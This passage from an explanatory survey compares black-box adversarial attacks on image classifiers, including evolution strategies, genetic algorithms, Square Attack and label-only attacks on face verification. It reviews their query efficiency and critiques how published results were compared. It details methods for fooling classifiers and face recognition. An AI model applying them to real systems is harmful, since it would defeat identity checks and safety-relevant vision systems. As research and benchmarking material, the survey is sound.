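The query counts almost certainly exclude failed attacks, because random search has a median of 5 even though it fails on most images. The counts are therefore best compared between methods with similar success rates. In targeted attacks on the same classifier with the same limit, full CMA-ES and GenAttack both succeeded on every image they attacked, and full CMA-ES needed less than half of GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries.

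Much of the speed of untargeted attacks comes from tiled noise rather than evolution, because the first few candidates are close to random guesses. On VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, the version restricted to +ε and −ε with 30 tiles per side succeeded on 99.5% of images and needed a median of two queries, so about half of the images needed almost no search. Evolution matters more for the remaining images and for targeted attacks, where a random guess seldom produces the chosen class.

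Restricting the tiles to the two ends made easy attacks faster but hard ones less reliable. In targeted attacks, it reduced the success rate of diagonal CMA-ES from 94.0% to 64.2%. The smaller search space may lack a suitable perturbation for some images. The random draws also make each score noisier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Full CMA-ES had the highest success rates, but its covariance matrix was probably not the reason. With 50 tiles per side, the search has at least 2,500 numbers, so replacing most of the matrix would take about 25 million queries. A typical untargeted attack ended after 259 queries. The matrix must therefore have stayed close to its starting value, except perhaps in one dominant direction during the longer targeted attacks. Averaging many parents and the step-size rule probably explain most of the success. Meunier and colleagues attribute the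 advantage over the diagonal version to greater precision.

They suggest that differential evolution did badly because it converges slowly when the best values are infinitely large. Its steps depend on the distances between candidates, so it cannot directly lengthen its steps after a run of successes. But they ran every method with the default settings of Nevergrad, a public software library, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Comparisons under equal conditions are rare, and in 2026 Zarzecki and Arabas still described the optimiser's effect on score-based attacks as under-explored.

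A tighter limit reduces the success rate of all these methods. With ε = 0.01, full CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4% of images in untargeted attacks and the Cauchy strategy on 72.1%.

Large tiles lowered the success rate on a harder target, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations. Full CMA-ES succeeded on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles per side and on 40.2% with 20. With 32 per side, which gives every pixel its own value, the success rate stayed at 40.2% but the average number of queries rose from 1,676 to 2,311. The 10-per-side tiles, each about three pixels wide, evidently excluded some perturbations that would have worked, while smaller tiles excluded few.

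An attacker can also search the pixels of small images directly. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) did this on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. Consensus-based optimisation keeps a set of candidates and moves each towards a weighted average that favours the better ones, while adding random noise. With a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a maximum of 10,000 queries, the method needed fewer queries than diagonal CMA-ES.

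CMA can stall when the search covers more numbers. In *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), the search covered over 30,000 numbers on ImageNet and also tried to keep the perturbation small. CMA alone did not find a satisfactory adversarial image, but it progressed fast enough early on to be a good starting point for EvoGrad, a method that learns to approximate the gradient.

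### Drawing the perturbation with shapes

Tiles have fixed positions, so the search can't place them where they would be most effective. In *Art-Attack*, Williams and Li (2022) evolve the positions as well, by building the perturbation from overlapping translucent shapes. The idea comes from evolutionary art, in which a program approximates a picture by adjusting coloured polygons.

A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten. A perturbation made of 100 circles is therefore a list of 700 numbers, whatever the size of the image. This is under 0.5% of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

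To score a candidate, the attacker draws its shapes on the photograph one after another, clips every value to within ε of the original, and submits the result. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a half-transparent circle has a red value of 0.6. The circle would raise a pixel with a red value of 0.2 by 0.20 and lower one with a red value of 0.9 by 0.15, but clipping limits both changes to 0.05. One circle can therefore raise some pixels and lower others, depending on the photograph beneath it. This lets the search produce finer patterns than flat patches, but only ones that follow the photograph's own light and dark areas.

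The search keeps one parent and makes one child at a time, like the (1+1) strategy. Each mutation changes a random selection of one shape's numbers, either shifting them by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 or replacing them with new random values. Occasionally it also changes the order in which the shapes overlap. The probability of replacement starts at zero and rises by 7.5 percentage points with each consecutive child that fails to improve on its parent, reaching 100% at the 14th. GenAttack instead makes its mutations gentler when progress stops. The difference may reflect the encoding, because a mutation here alters only one shape.

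Williams and Li tested the attack on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 0.05. For each classifier, they took 100 correctly classified images and tried each of the nine wrong classes as the target, with a limit of 10,000 queries per attack. The table gives the range over the three classifiers, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Shapes | Numbers to search | Targeted success | Average queries |
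|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |

The results for five circles show how an encoding can be too restrictive. The attack caps a circle's radius at about five pixels on these images, so each circle covers at most 9% of the image, and five circles leave more than half of it unchanged. Rectangles and triangles have no such cap, and five of them do much better. With 100 circles, coverage is no longer a problem, and the small size becomes an advantage because each circle can alter one area without disturbing the rest. Adding too many triangles or rectangles reduced the success rate.

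Williams and Li report that even their worst settings beat GenAttack, but they restricted GenAttack's noise to a grid of 8 by 8 values per colour channel. When GenAttack could change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its original success rate was 96.5%, close to that of 100 circles, although it had up to 100,000 queries per image. The coarse grid may therefore explain much of GenAttack's poor result. Williams and Li also left ImageNet to future work, so they didn't test the encoding's main advantage, which is that the list doesn't get longer as the image grows.

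### Circles that mislead an explanation

Translucent circles can also be used to produce a misleading explanation of a classifier's answer. An explanation method maps the parts of an image that led the classifier to its answer. A doctor might use this map to check that a network based its diagnosis on a tumour rather than on a label in the corner of the scan. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025) use an evolution strategy to find circles that disrupt the map.

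Earlier black-box attacks on several explanation methods changed individual pixels, needed many queries, and had trouble with coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM builds its map from one of the network's last layers, where the grid is often 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 image, and LIME gives a single score to each segment of the image. Changes to scattered pixels can average out at this scale, whereas a circle can cover much of a grid cell or segment. Williams and colleagues report that circles outperform the earlier attacks on medical and natural images, and they attribute the greater efficiency to having fewer numbers to tune.

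The number of queries depends on who computes the explanation. LIME makes its map by running the classifier on many altered copies of an image, often hundreds or more. The attacker makes only one request per candidate if a service returns the finished map, but has to query the classifier for every altered copy if they run LIME themselves.

### Searching inside an image generator

Using an image generator reduces the number of values to search even further. Nesmachnow and Toutouh's genetic algorithm evolves the generator's random input, called the latent vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this vector has only 80.

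Changing one number in the latent vector can alter the slant of a digit, the thickness of its strokes or the whole background. A small change to the vector may therefore change almost every pixel, so limiting changes to the vector doesn't limit how much the image changes. The search also has no original photograph to stay close to. To disguise a particular photograph, the attacker would first have to find a vector that reproduces it and then stay near that vector. Many photographs have no such vector, because a generator can produce only images similar to those it learned from.

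This makes the method better suited to testing a classifier than to altering a particular image. It can expose mistakes on realistic inputs that lie far from any test photograph, but it can't reveal a weakness to faint noise if the generator never produces it. The tests also need reliable labels. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no experiment with human viewers, and the successful attacks alone number in the millions.

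They also compared the genetic algorithm with a local search given the same number of evaluations. The local search mutates one vector with Gaussian noise and restarts from a new one after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With the better of the two fitness functions, the genetic algorithm produced 28% more attacks than the local search on the digit classifier (523,273 versus 410,017) and 36% more on CIFAR-10 (2,990,348 versus 2,193,465). Its advantage varied by digit, from 9% more attacks for the digit 1 to 2.6 times as many for the digit 6.

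These counts favour the genetic algorithm because they include every attack image, however similar the images are. Once a population has gathered around one successful vector, nearly every child may count as another attack. The local search falls behind in the count each time it restarts, even though restarting may lead it to a different kind of mistake. The number of evaluations before the first success would be more useful to someone who needs only one adversarial image, and the number of distinct mistakes found would be more useful to someone testing a classifier.

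## How many queries do these methods need compared with their rivals?

Someone who needs only one adversarial perturbation will judge a search by how many queries it takes to find one. The main rivals of evolutionary search are gradient estimation and random search with a single candidate. When GenAttack appeared in 2018, it needed slightly fewer queries than the newest gradient estimators, but a year later a random search needed fewer than any of them.

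### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO (zeroth order optimisation), from 2017, takes Carlini and Wagner's attack and replaces the gradient with measured differences. Let f be the score that the attacker wants to raise. To find its slope for one value in the image, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and computes

[f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Each slope takes two queries, which gives the 536,406 for a full gradient mentioned earlier. ZOO avoids this by measuring the slopes of a few values and updating only those. Alzantot and colleagues point out that this can still be slow when there are many values, so ZOO also needs to shrink the noise grid and concentrate on the values that seem to matter most.

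In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked image classifiers with a cheaper estimator, natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes every value at once. The attacker draws n random vectors uᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution, queries the model at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ for each one, and computes

g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The number σ sets how far the samples lie from x. The result estimates the slope of f averaged over Gaussian noise around x. Computing this estimate takes 2n queries, however many values the image has.

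Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient of f is (2, −1). Along u₁ = (1, 0.5), f changes at a rate of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so this sample contributes 1.5 × (1, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.75), whose second number has the wrong sign. Along u₂ = (0.5, −1), the rate is 2 and the contribution is (1, −2). The average of the two contributions, (1.25, −0.625), points in the same direction as the true gradient.

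The estimate is much noisier on a real image. With 50 pairs of queries and 268,203 values, the part along the true gradient is typically about 1.4% of the estimate's length. The attack still makes progress because the errors in successive estimates mostly cancel and the small correct parts add up.

NES began as an evolution strategy. Its samples form a population around the mean x, and each update moves the mean towards the better ones, much as in CMA-ES. In an attack, however, the attacker uses NES only to estimate the gradient g, then takes the kind of step that someone with the model's weights would take. The attacker then discards all the samples, without keeping any as parents, and draws new ones around the new image. Samples that lower f are as useful as those that raise it, because the attacker can move in the opposite direction.

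AutoZOOM, also from 2018, improves on ZOO by measuring slopes along random directions that change all the values at once. It also searches over compressed noise, which Zarzecki and Arabas credit with reducing ZOO's queries by 93%.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used neither gradients nor a population. Under an L-infinity limit ε, their search keeps one perturbation in which every value is +ε or −ε, except where this would push a pixel outside its valid range. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign for every colour channel, and then repeats three steps:

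1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Draw +ε or −ε for each colour channel and apply it to every pixel in the square.
3. Query the model and keep the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the best wrong class.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 299 by 299 image, they start 67 pixels wide and are 4 pixels wide after 8,000 queries.

This is close to the (1+1) evolution strategy. The main differences are that the step size doesn't depend on recent successes and that each change covers a compact patch of the image.

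The patches are square because a change affects a convolutional filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. Among shapes of the same area, a square contains the largest number of whole windows. For a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 whole windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the network on essentially all images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

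| Pixels changed in each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

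Every row uses the same rule for accepting a change, yet the average number of queries falls from 401 to 73. How a search proposes changes can therefore matter more than whether it is evolutionary. The effect of proposals also complicates comparisons with GenAttack, which mutates values independently but resizes its noise grid, so neighbouring pixels change together.

### Targeted attacks

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with the three gradient estimators on Inception-v3, using random target classes.

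| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | Not given | 13,099 | 0.75 |
| NES | Not given | 14,737 | 0.05 |
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 | 0.05 |

GenAttack's advantage over ZOO is larger than the factor of 236 between their median query counts, because ZOO's median covers only the 18% of images on which ZOO succeeded, and these were probably among the easiest. ZOO's median is also more than twice the 1,000,000 queries that GenAttack was allowed per image.

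The comparison with AutoZOOM is less informative because its perturbations changed some values by up to 15 times GenAttack's limit. AutoZOOM has a further stage that shrinks the perturbation, but Alzantot and colleagues counted only the queries before the first success. The fairest comparison is with NES, which had the same limit as GenAttack and needed about a third more queries, but the missing success rate makes this difference hard to interpret.

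Andriushchenko and colleagues later attacked the same type of network with the same limit, using 1,000 images and up to 100,000 queries per image. They took most of the rivals' results from Meunier and colleagues' tests with tiled noise. Among these rivals, Bandits estimates the gradient, reusing information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the gradient's signs. Parsimonious is a local search that chooses +ε or −ε for each block of a grid, then refines the grid.

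The averages they report leave out failed attacks. If a fraction s of attacks succeed after q queries on average, and each failure uses the full allowance B, the average over all images is

s × q + (1 − s) × B.

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average, successes only | Average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 92.5% | 18,053 | 25,341 | 30,900 |
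| SignHunter | 98.9% | 5,481 | 8,814 | 9,800 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 5,116 | 7,184 | 7,200 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES with tiles | 94.0% | 3,797 | 6,768 | 12,400 |
| Full CMA-ES with tiles | 100% | 4,692 | 6,662 | 6,700 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,859 | 4,584 | 4,600 |

Square Attack's median query count is about a quarter of GenAttack's, and both succeeded on every image. The best evolutionary method in the table, full CMA-ES, needed about 45% more queries than Square Attack on average. Diagonal CMA-ES has a lower median than full CMA-ES but needs nearly twice as many queries when failures are included.

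For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried minimising the leading class's advantage over the target class. This worked poorly on ImageNet, probably because the leading class keeps changing and a step against one class can undo a step against another. They switched to minimising −log p, where p is the target class's probability. This ranks candidates in the same order as GenAttack's fitness function.

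Square Attack doesn't have the lowest failure rate under every limit. In targeted attacks with an L2 limit of 5, it failed on 33.5% of images, while Bandits failed on 24.5% and SimBA on 25.5%.

### Untargeted attacks

Untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers need far fewer queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image, again with ε = 0.05. The table gives each method's average and median query counts over successful attacks.

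| Attack | Success, Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 / 218 | 727 / 136 | 394 / 36 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 / 95 | 129 / 39 | 95 / 43 |
| Full CMA-ES with tiles | 99.2% | 630 / 259 | 270 / 143 | 219 / 107 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, tiles of +ε or −ε | 97.7% | 424 / 20 | 417 / 20 | 211 / 2 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 / 24 | 73 / 11 | 31 / 1 |

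Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. On Inception-v3, diagonal CMA-ES has a slightly lower median than Square Attack, but its average is more than twice as high. The two need about the same number of queries on easy images, and Square Attack needs far fewer on the rest.

Square Attack's average query count also depends little on the random seed, with a standard deviation of only 2 queries over ten runs on ResNet-50.

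### Adding a population to Square Attack

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) describes QuEry Attack, a genetic algorithm built around the same stripes and squares. The attack is untargeted and keeps 70 candidates. It chooses each parent by drawing 25 of them at random and taking the best, so the best of the 70 is chosen about a third of the time. Crossover turns both images into lists of pixels and swaps the stretch between two random points. Unlike GenAttack's value-by-value crossover, this can pass on whole bands of neighbouring rows. Mutation adds a random square.

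Each pair of parents contributes three candidates to the next generation: two mutated children and an unmutated version of one of them. Twenty-three pairs produce 69 candidates, and the elite fills the last of the 70 places.

Lapid and colleagues compared QuEry Attack with Square Attack on 200 images from each dataset, allowing each attack up to 84,000 queries per ImageNet image. The limits in the table are brightness levels out of 255.

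| Network and limit | QuEry success | QuEry median | Square success | Square median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, 12 | 100% | 22 | 95.5% | 32 |
| ResNet-50, 12 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 26 |
| VGG-16, 12 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 5 |
| Inception-v3, 6 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ResNet-50, 6 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| VGG-16, 6 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

QuEry Attack's lead at a limit of 12 can't come from evolution. All three of its medians are below 70 queries, so the typical attack ended while the program was still scoring the starting population and had only tried random stripes. Its medians are almost the same as the 24, 11 and 1 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for Square Attack at a limit of 12.75. The version of Square Attack in Lapid and colleagues' comparison, from a public software library, needed somewhat more queries.

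At a limit of 6, the typical attack lasted two to four generations, so selection and crossover had some chance to help. QuEry Attack's median was lower on two networks and higher on the third, but none of the differences was large.

On CIFAR-10, QuEry Attack has a clearer lead in success rate, but the Square Attack baseline looks faulty. Square Attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the perturbation limit rose from 6 to 24. It should normally rise, because a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. The library's code or settings may be responsible for the drop.

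Lapid and colleagues also include a particle swarm method, which moves candidates towards the best positions found so far. They ran it on only one network per dataset and copied the results into the rows for the other networks, so those copied rows aren't a real comparison. The experiments show that stripes and squares work well inside a genetic algorithm, but not that using a population reduces the number of queries.

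### Seven optimisers under the same conditions

Zarzecki and Arabas changed only the attack's optimiser. To support their claim that the problem has many local optima, they mapped the perturbations from repeated local searches on two CIFAR-10 images. The searches never changed some parts of the images and changed others only in some runs. They took this as a reason to try global optimisers.

Each optimiser tried to maximise

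−log p − α × (size of the perturbation),

where p is the true class's probability and α sets the penalty on size. Zarzecki and Arabas define the size as the squared L2 norm, but their reported scores fit the norm itself much better. All seven methods shared the population of 500 and otherwise used a software library's default settings.

GEN is a classical evolutionary algorithm and DE is basic differential evolution. JADE, SADE and SHADE are versions of DE that adjust their own settings. JADE makes its mutants from

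xᵢ + F × (top − xᵢ) + F × (b − c),

where "top" is a random choice from the best few per cent of the population. It draws a new F for each child from a distribution centred on a running average of the values that have worked. Suppose two children beat their parents with F = 0.4 and F = 0.8. JADE averages these as (0.4² + 0.8²) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.67, slightly above the ordinary mean of 0.6, which keeps the steps from becoming too short. If the old centre was 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new centre is 0.517. JADE adjusts the crossover rate CR in a similar way.

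SHADE stores several of these averages and picks one at random for each child, so one misleading generation has less influence. SADE also learns which of several mutation formulas works best. The Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) moves all candidates towards the three best, and INFO moves them using weighted averages of other candidates.

The next table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10. The last column shows when the first success came, on average, for ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1.

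| Optimiser | ε = 0.1, α = 0 | ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, α = 0 | ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 | First success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 24.68% | 61.04% | 57.14% | 97.40% | 4.2 |
| DE | 28.57% | 59.74% | 59.74% | 74.03% | 5.4 |
| JADE | 27.27% | 50.65% | 54.55% | 81.82% | 6.2 |
| SADE | 28.57% | 37.66% | 55.84% | 66.23% | 4.8 |
| SHADE | 25.97% | 40.26% | 55.84% | 89.61% | 15.4 |
| GWO | 1.30% | 32.47% | 10.39% | 62.34% | 9.4 |
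| INFO | 25.97% | 25.97% | 53.25% | 53.25% | 1.0 |

The image sets seem to be very small. Every CIFAR-10 percentage is a multiple of 1/77, and every ImageNet percentage is a multiple of 1/20, which suggests 77 and 20 images. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but if each run counted separately, the rates would vary in much finer steps. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, GEN and GWO reached 90% and all four versions of DE reached 80%, a difference of probably just two images.

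Zarzecki and Arabas call their first-success figure a number of queries, but it must be a number of iterations, each with 500 candidates. With α = 0, the figure was exactly 1 for every successful attack on CIFAR-10. One of 500 random candidates could quite plausibly have fooled the classifier each time, but the very first candidate could hardly have done so in every successful attack. Counted in iterations, GEN's 4.2 would mean roughly 2,000 queries, and SHADE's 15.4 nearly 8,000.

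This also means that without a penalty, the perturbations' effect came entirely from the starting noise. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty guides the search to better perturbations. However, something seems to have gone wrong in the runs without one. A penalty can only lower a perturbation's score, yet at ε = 0.2 GEN's average best score was 1.69 without the penalty and 2.63 with it. Even judged only by the true class's probability, the search without a penalty did worse. One possible cause is that those runs stopped after the first iteration.

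The ranking also depends on the penalty. At ε = 0.1, GEN leads GWO by 61% to 32% with α = 0.1, but GWO leads by 65% to 34% with α = 100. Zarzecki and Arabas say that GEN and SHADE found the smallest perturbations. GEN's may be small only because its candidates still resemble the starting noise. Its successful perturbations had an average size of 0.057, close to the root-mean-square size of 0.058 for uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1.

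With ε = 0.01, no reported success rate was much above 5% on CIFAR-10, and no method succeeded on ImageNet. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, five of the seven methods fooled the ImageNet classifier on every image.

The study includes no random search or gradient estimator, so it can't show whether evolutionary methods need fewer queries. The starting noise was also inefficient. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0, 500 noisy candidates per image fooled ResNet-18 on about half of the ImageNet images. Square Attack needed 11 queries or fewer for half of its successes on ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05. The networks differ, but the gap again suggests that the shape of the noise matters a great deal.

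### Why query counts are hard to compare

An attack that succeeds on more images can average more queries because it also succeeds on harder ones. In untargeted L2 attacks on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only images on which SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

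The number of queries depends heavily on the perturbation limit, ε. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 4/255, about a third of its size, raised Square Attack's median from 24 to 391 queries on Inception-v3, from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50 and from 1 to 115 on VGG-16. These increases are larger than most of the differences between competing attacks. Counts also vary widely between networks, so a count from one network is a poor guide to the count on another.

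A higher query limit can raise both the success rate and the average number of queries, because it lets the search finish on difficult images. The tests above allowed from 10,000 to 1,000,000 queries per image, which makes their results hard to compare. A graph of success rate against queries avoids this problem, since readers can compare the attacks at any limit.

Errors in the code can also distort a comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published Bandits code did not scale the pixels for the network when choosing which images to attack. After they fixed this, the failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with the 8.4% originally published.

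### Models trained to resist perturbations

Most of these comparisons use undefended networks, which are so easy to fool that the starting pattern may decide the result. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested untargeted black-box attacks on ImageNet models trained to resist perturbations, using 5,000 images and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Most of the attacks relied on substitute models.

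Square Attack was the strongest black-box method, but it succeeded on only 15% to 21% of images for three ResNet models with standard adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images. On four larger models with more elaborate training, it succeeded on about 9%, and no other black-box attack exceeded 2%. AutoAttack, which can use gradients, succeeded on 43% to 51% for the ResNets and 26% to 28% for the larger models, so Square Attack missed many perturbations that existed within the limit.

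Djilani and colleagues' benchmark doesn't show how evolutionary methods compare, because they did not test a genetic algorithm, differential evolution or CMA-ES. Lapid and colleagues, however, used QuEry Attack against a WideResNet-50-2, an ImageNet model trained to resist perturbations. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of images with a median of 1,187 queries, under a perturbation limit of 6/255 and a maximum of 126,000 queries per image.

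That result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark. Djilani and colleagues tested a WideResNet-50-2 from the same public collection, RobustBench. At a limit of 4/255, Square Attack succeeded on 15.1% of images and AutoAttack on 42.9%. The earlier result's higher limit must explain some of the difference. But if both groups attacked the same trained network, it would be surprising if two extra brightness levels let a search without gradients succeed more than twice as often as AutoAttack did.

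## What if the model returns only a label?

The attacks compared so far mostly rank their candidates by the model's probabilities. If the model returns only a label, almost every small change to an image gets the same label as the original. GenAttack's six starting candidates would then normally have the same fitness, so selection would pick parents at random.

An attacker can estimate the missing probability by querying many noisy copies of a candidate and counting how many get the target label. Ilyas and colleagues combined this with their NES gradient estimator. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* that this requires many queries. With 25 queries for each probability and 40 samples for each gradient, one step takes 1,000 queries.

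### Starting on the wrong side of the boundary

The usual remedy is to start from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and to bring it closer while the label stays wrong. In a targeted attack, the starting image can be any photograph of the target class. In an untargeted attack, random noise will often do. The attacker then minimises

L(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ if x′ has a wrong label (or the target label), and ∞ otherwise.

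Candidates differ in their distance from the original image, so selection can rank them again. The attacker can compute these distances without querying the model, discard any candidate that is farther from the original than its parent, and use queries only to check the labels of the rest. Since the search always has an image that fools the model, researchers usually report how small the perturbation is after a given number of queries.

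Each image can be pictured as a point. The original lies inside the region that the model labels correctly, and the starting image lies somewhere beyond the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The smallest adversarial perturbation leads from the original to the nearest point across this boundary. Moving the starting image straight towards the original soon reaches the boundary, but usually not at the point nearest the original, so the search then has to move along the boundary to get closer.

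Take an image with only two pixels, a and b, both black, so the original is (0, 0). Suppose the model gives a wrong label whenever 3a + 4b is at least 2. The misclassified point nearest the original is (0.24, 0.32), at a distance of 0.40. An attacker who starts from (0.8, 0) and moves straight toward the original meets the boundary at (0.67, 0), at a distance of 0.67. The search in the table instead combines random noise with a move that covers 20% of the distance to the original.

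| Query | Noise | Pull | New image | 3a + 4b | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.10) | (−0.16, 0) | (0.59, 0.10) | 2.17 | 0.60 | Accept |
| 2 | (0.03, −0.06) | (−0.118, −0.02) | (0.502, 0.02) | 1.59 | 0.50 | Reject, label correct |
| 3 | (−0.06, 0.12) | (−0.118, −0.02) | (0.412, 0.20) | 2.04 | 0.46 | Accept |

The second image is closer than its parent but has crossed the boundary, so the attacker returns to the first image. Using only labels, the attacker has reduced the distance from 0.80 to 0.46 in three queries.

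The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is an early search of this kind. It draws random steps from a simple distribution and adjusts their size as it goes. On standard image tasks, its final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient attacks, but it needs many queries to find them.

A candidate can also be a direction from the original, and its fitness is then the distance at which the label changes. Measuring that distance by binary search takes several queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by testing two directions at the same distance and preferring the one that fools the model. In the two-pixel example, brightening only b changes the label at 0.50, and brightening only a changes it at 0.67. Two queries at 0.60 show that b is better without measuring either distance exactly.

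### An evolution strategy for faces

Dong and colleagues attacked face recognition systems with a (1+1) evolution strategy. A face verification system checks whether two photographs show the same person and returns only yes or no. The attacker alters a photograph so that the system either no longer recognises the person (a dodging attack) or mistakes them for someone else (an impersonation attack).

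The photographs have 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, but the search uses a grid of 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075. It keeps one image x′ that already fools the system and repeats these steps:

1. Draw Gaussian noise for the grid. Each value has its own variance, and the overall scale σ is 1% of the current distance from the original.
2. Keep the noise at a twentieth of the grid values, about 304, and set the rest to zero. Values with larger variances are more likely to be kept.
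3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear resizing.
4. Add a pull towards the original, μ(x − x′).
5. Move to the new image if it is closer to the original and still fools the system.

The pull matters far more here than in two dimensions, where a random step has a fair chance of leading closer to the original. In 37,632 dimensions, a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction of the original, so it increases the distance. If noise with σ at 1% of the distance were added to every value of the photograph, the noise would be about 1.9 times as long as the distance, and the new image would be more than twice as far from the original.

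Dong and colleagues prove a limit on how often noise without a pull can succeed. When all the variances are 1, the chance is at most 4d²/(σ²n²), where d is the distance and n the number of values. This comes to about 1 in 35,000 here, but the bound is loose and the true chance is practically zero. Weaker noise would bring the image closer more often, but only by tiny amounts. Even at the best noise strength, halving the distance would take more than 100,000 draws.

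A strong pull often crosses the boundary, and a weak one makes little progress. The attack therefore adjusts μ by

μ ← μ × exp(P − 1/5),

where P is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. If 40% succeeded, the pull grows by 22%, and if none did, it shrinks by 18%. The one-fifth target is the same as in the (1+1) strategy used with tiles, where it controlled the size of the noise.

The variances come from a simplified form of diagonal CMA-ES. After each success with noise z, the attack updates an evolution path p and then the variance cᵢ of each grid value:

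p ← 0.99p + 0.141z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001pᵢ².

A grid value that has moved the same way in several successful steps gets a larger variance, so later steps change it more often and by more. This learning is slow, since replacing half of the starting variance takes about 700 successes, or roughly 3,500 queries if one in five succeeds.

The table compares this attack with the Boundary Attack. It gives the typical change to each pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255, converted from the paper's average squared errors. The face results come from 500 pairs of photographs and the ImageNet results from 100 images.

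| Model and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace, dodging | Boundary | 38.7 | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| SphereFace, dodging | Evolutionary | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| SphereFace, impersonation | Boundary | 31.2 | 20.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| SphereFace, impersonation | Evolutionary | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | Boundary | 51.0 | 34.2 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
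| Inception-v3, untargeted | Evolutionary | 18.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | Boundary | 49.0 | 37.8 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | Evolutionary | 30.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

On face images, the evolutionary attack is mainly faster than the Boundary Attack. Its perturbations are about a tenth as large after 5,000 queries, but nearly the same size after 100,000. On ImageNet, it also ends with clearly smaller perturbations, especially in targeted attacks.

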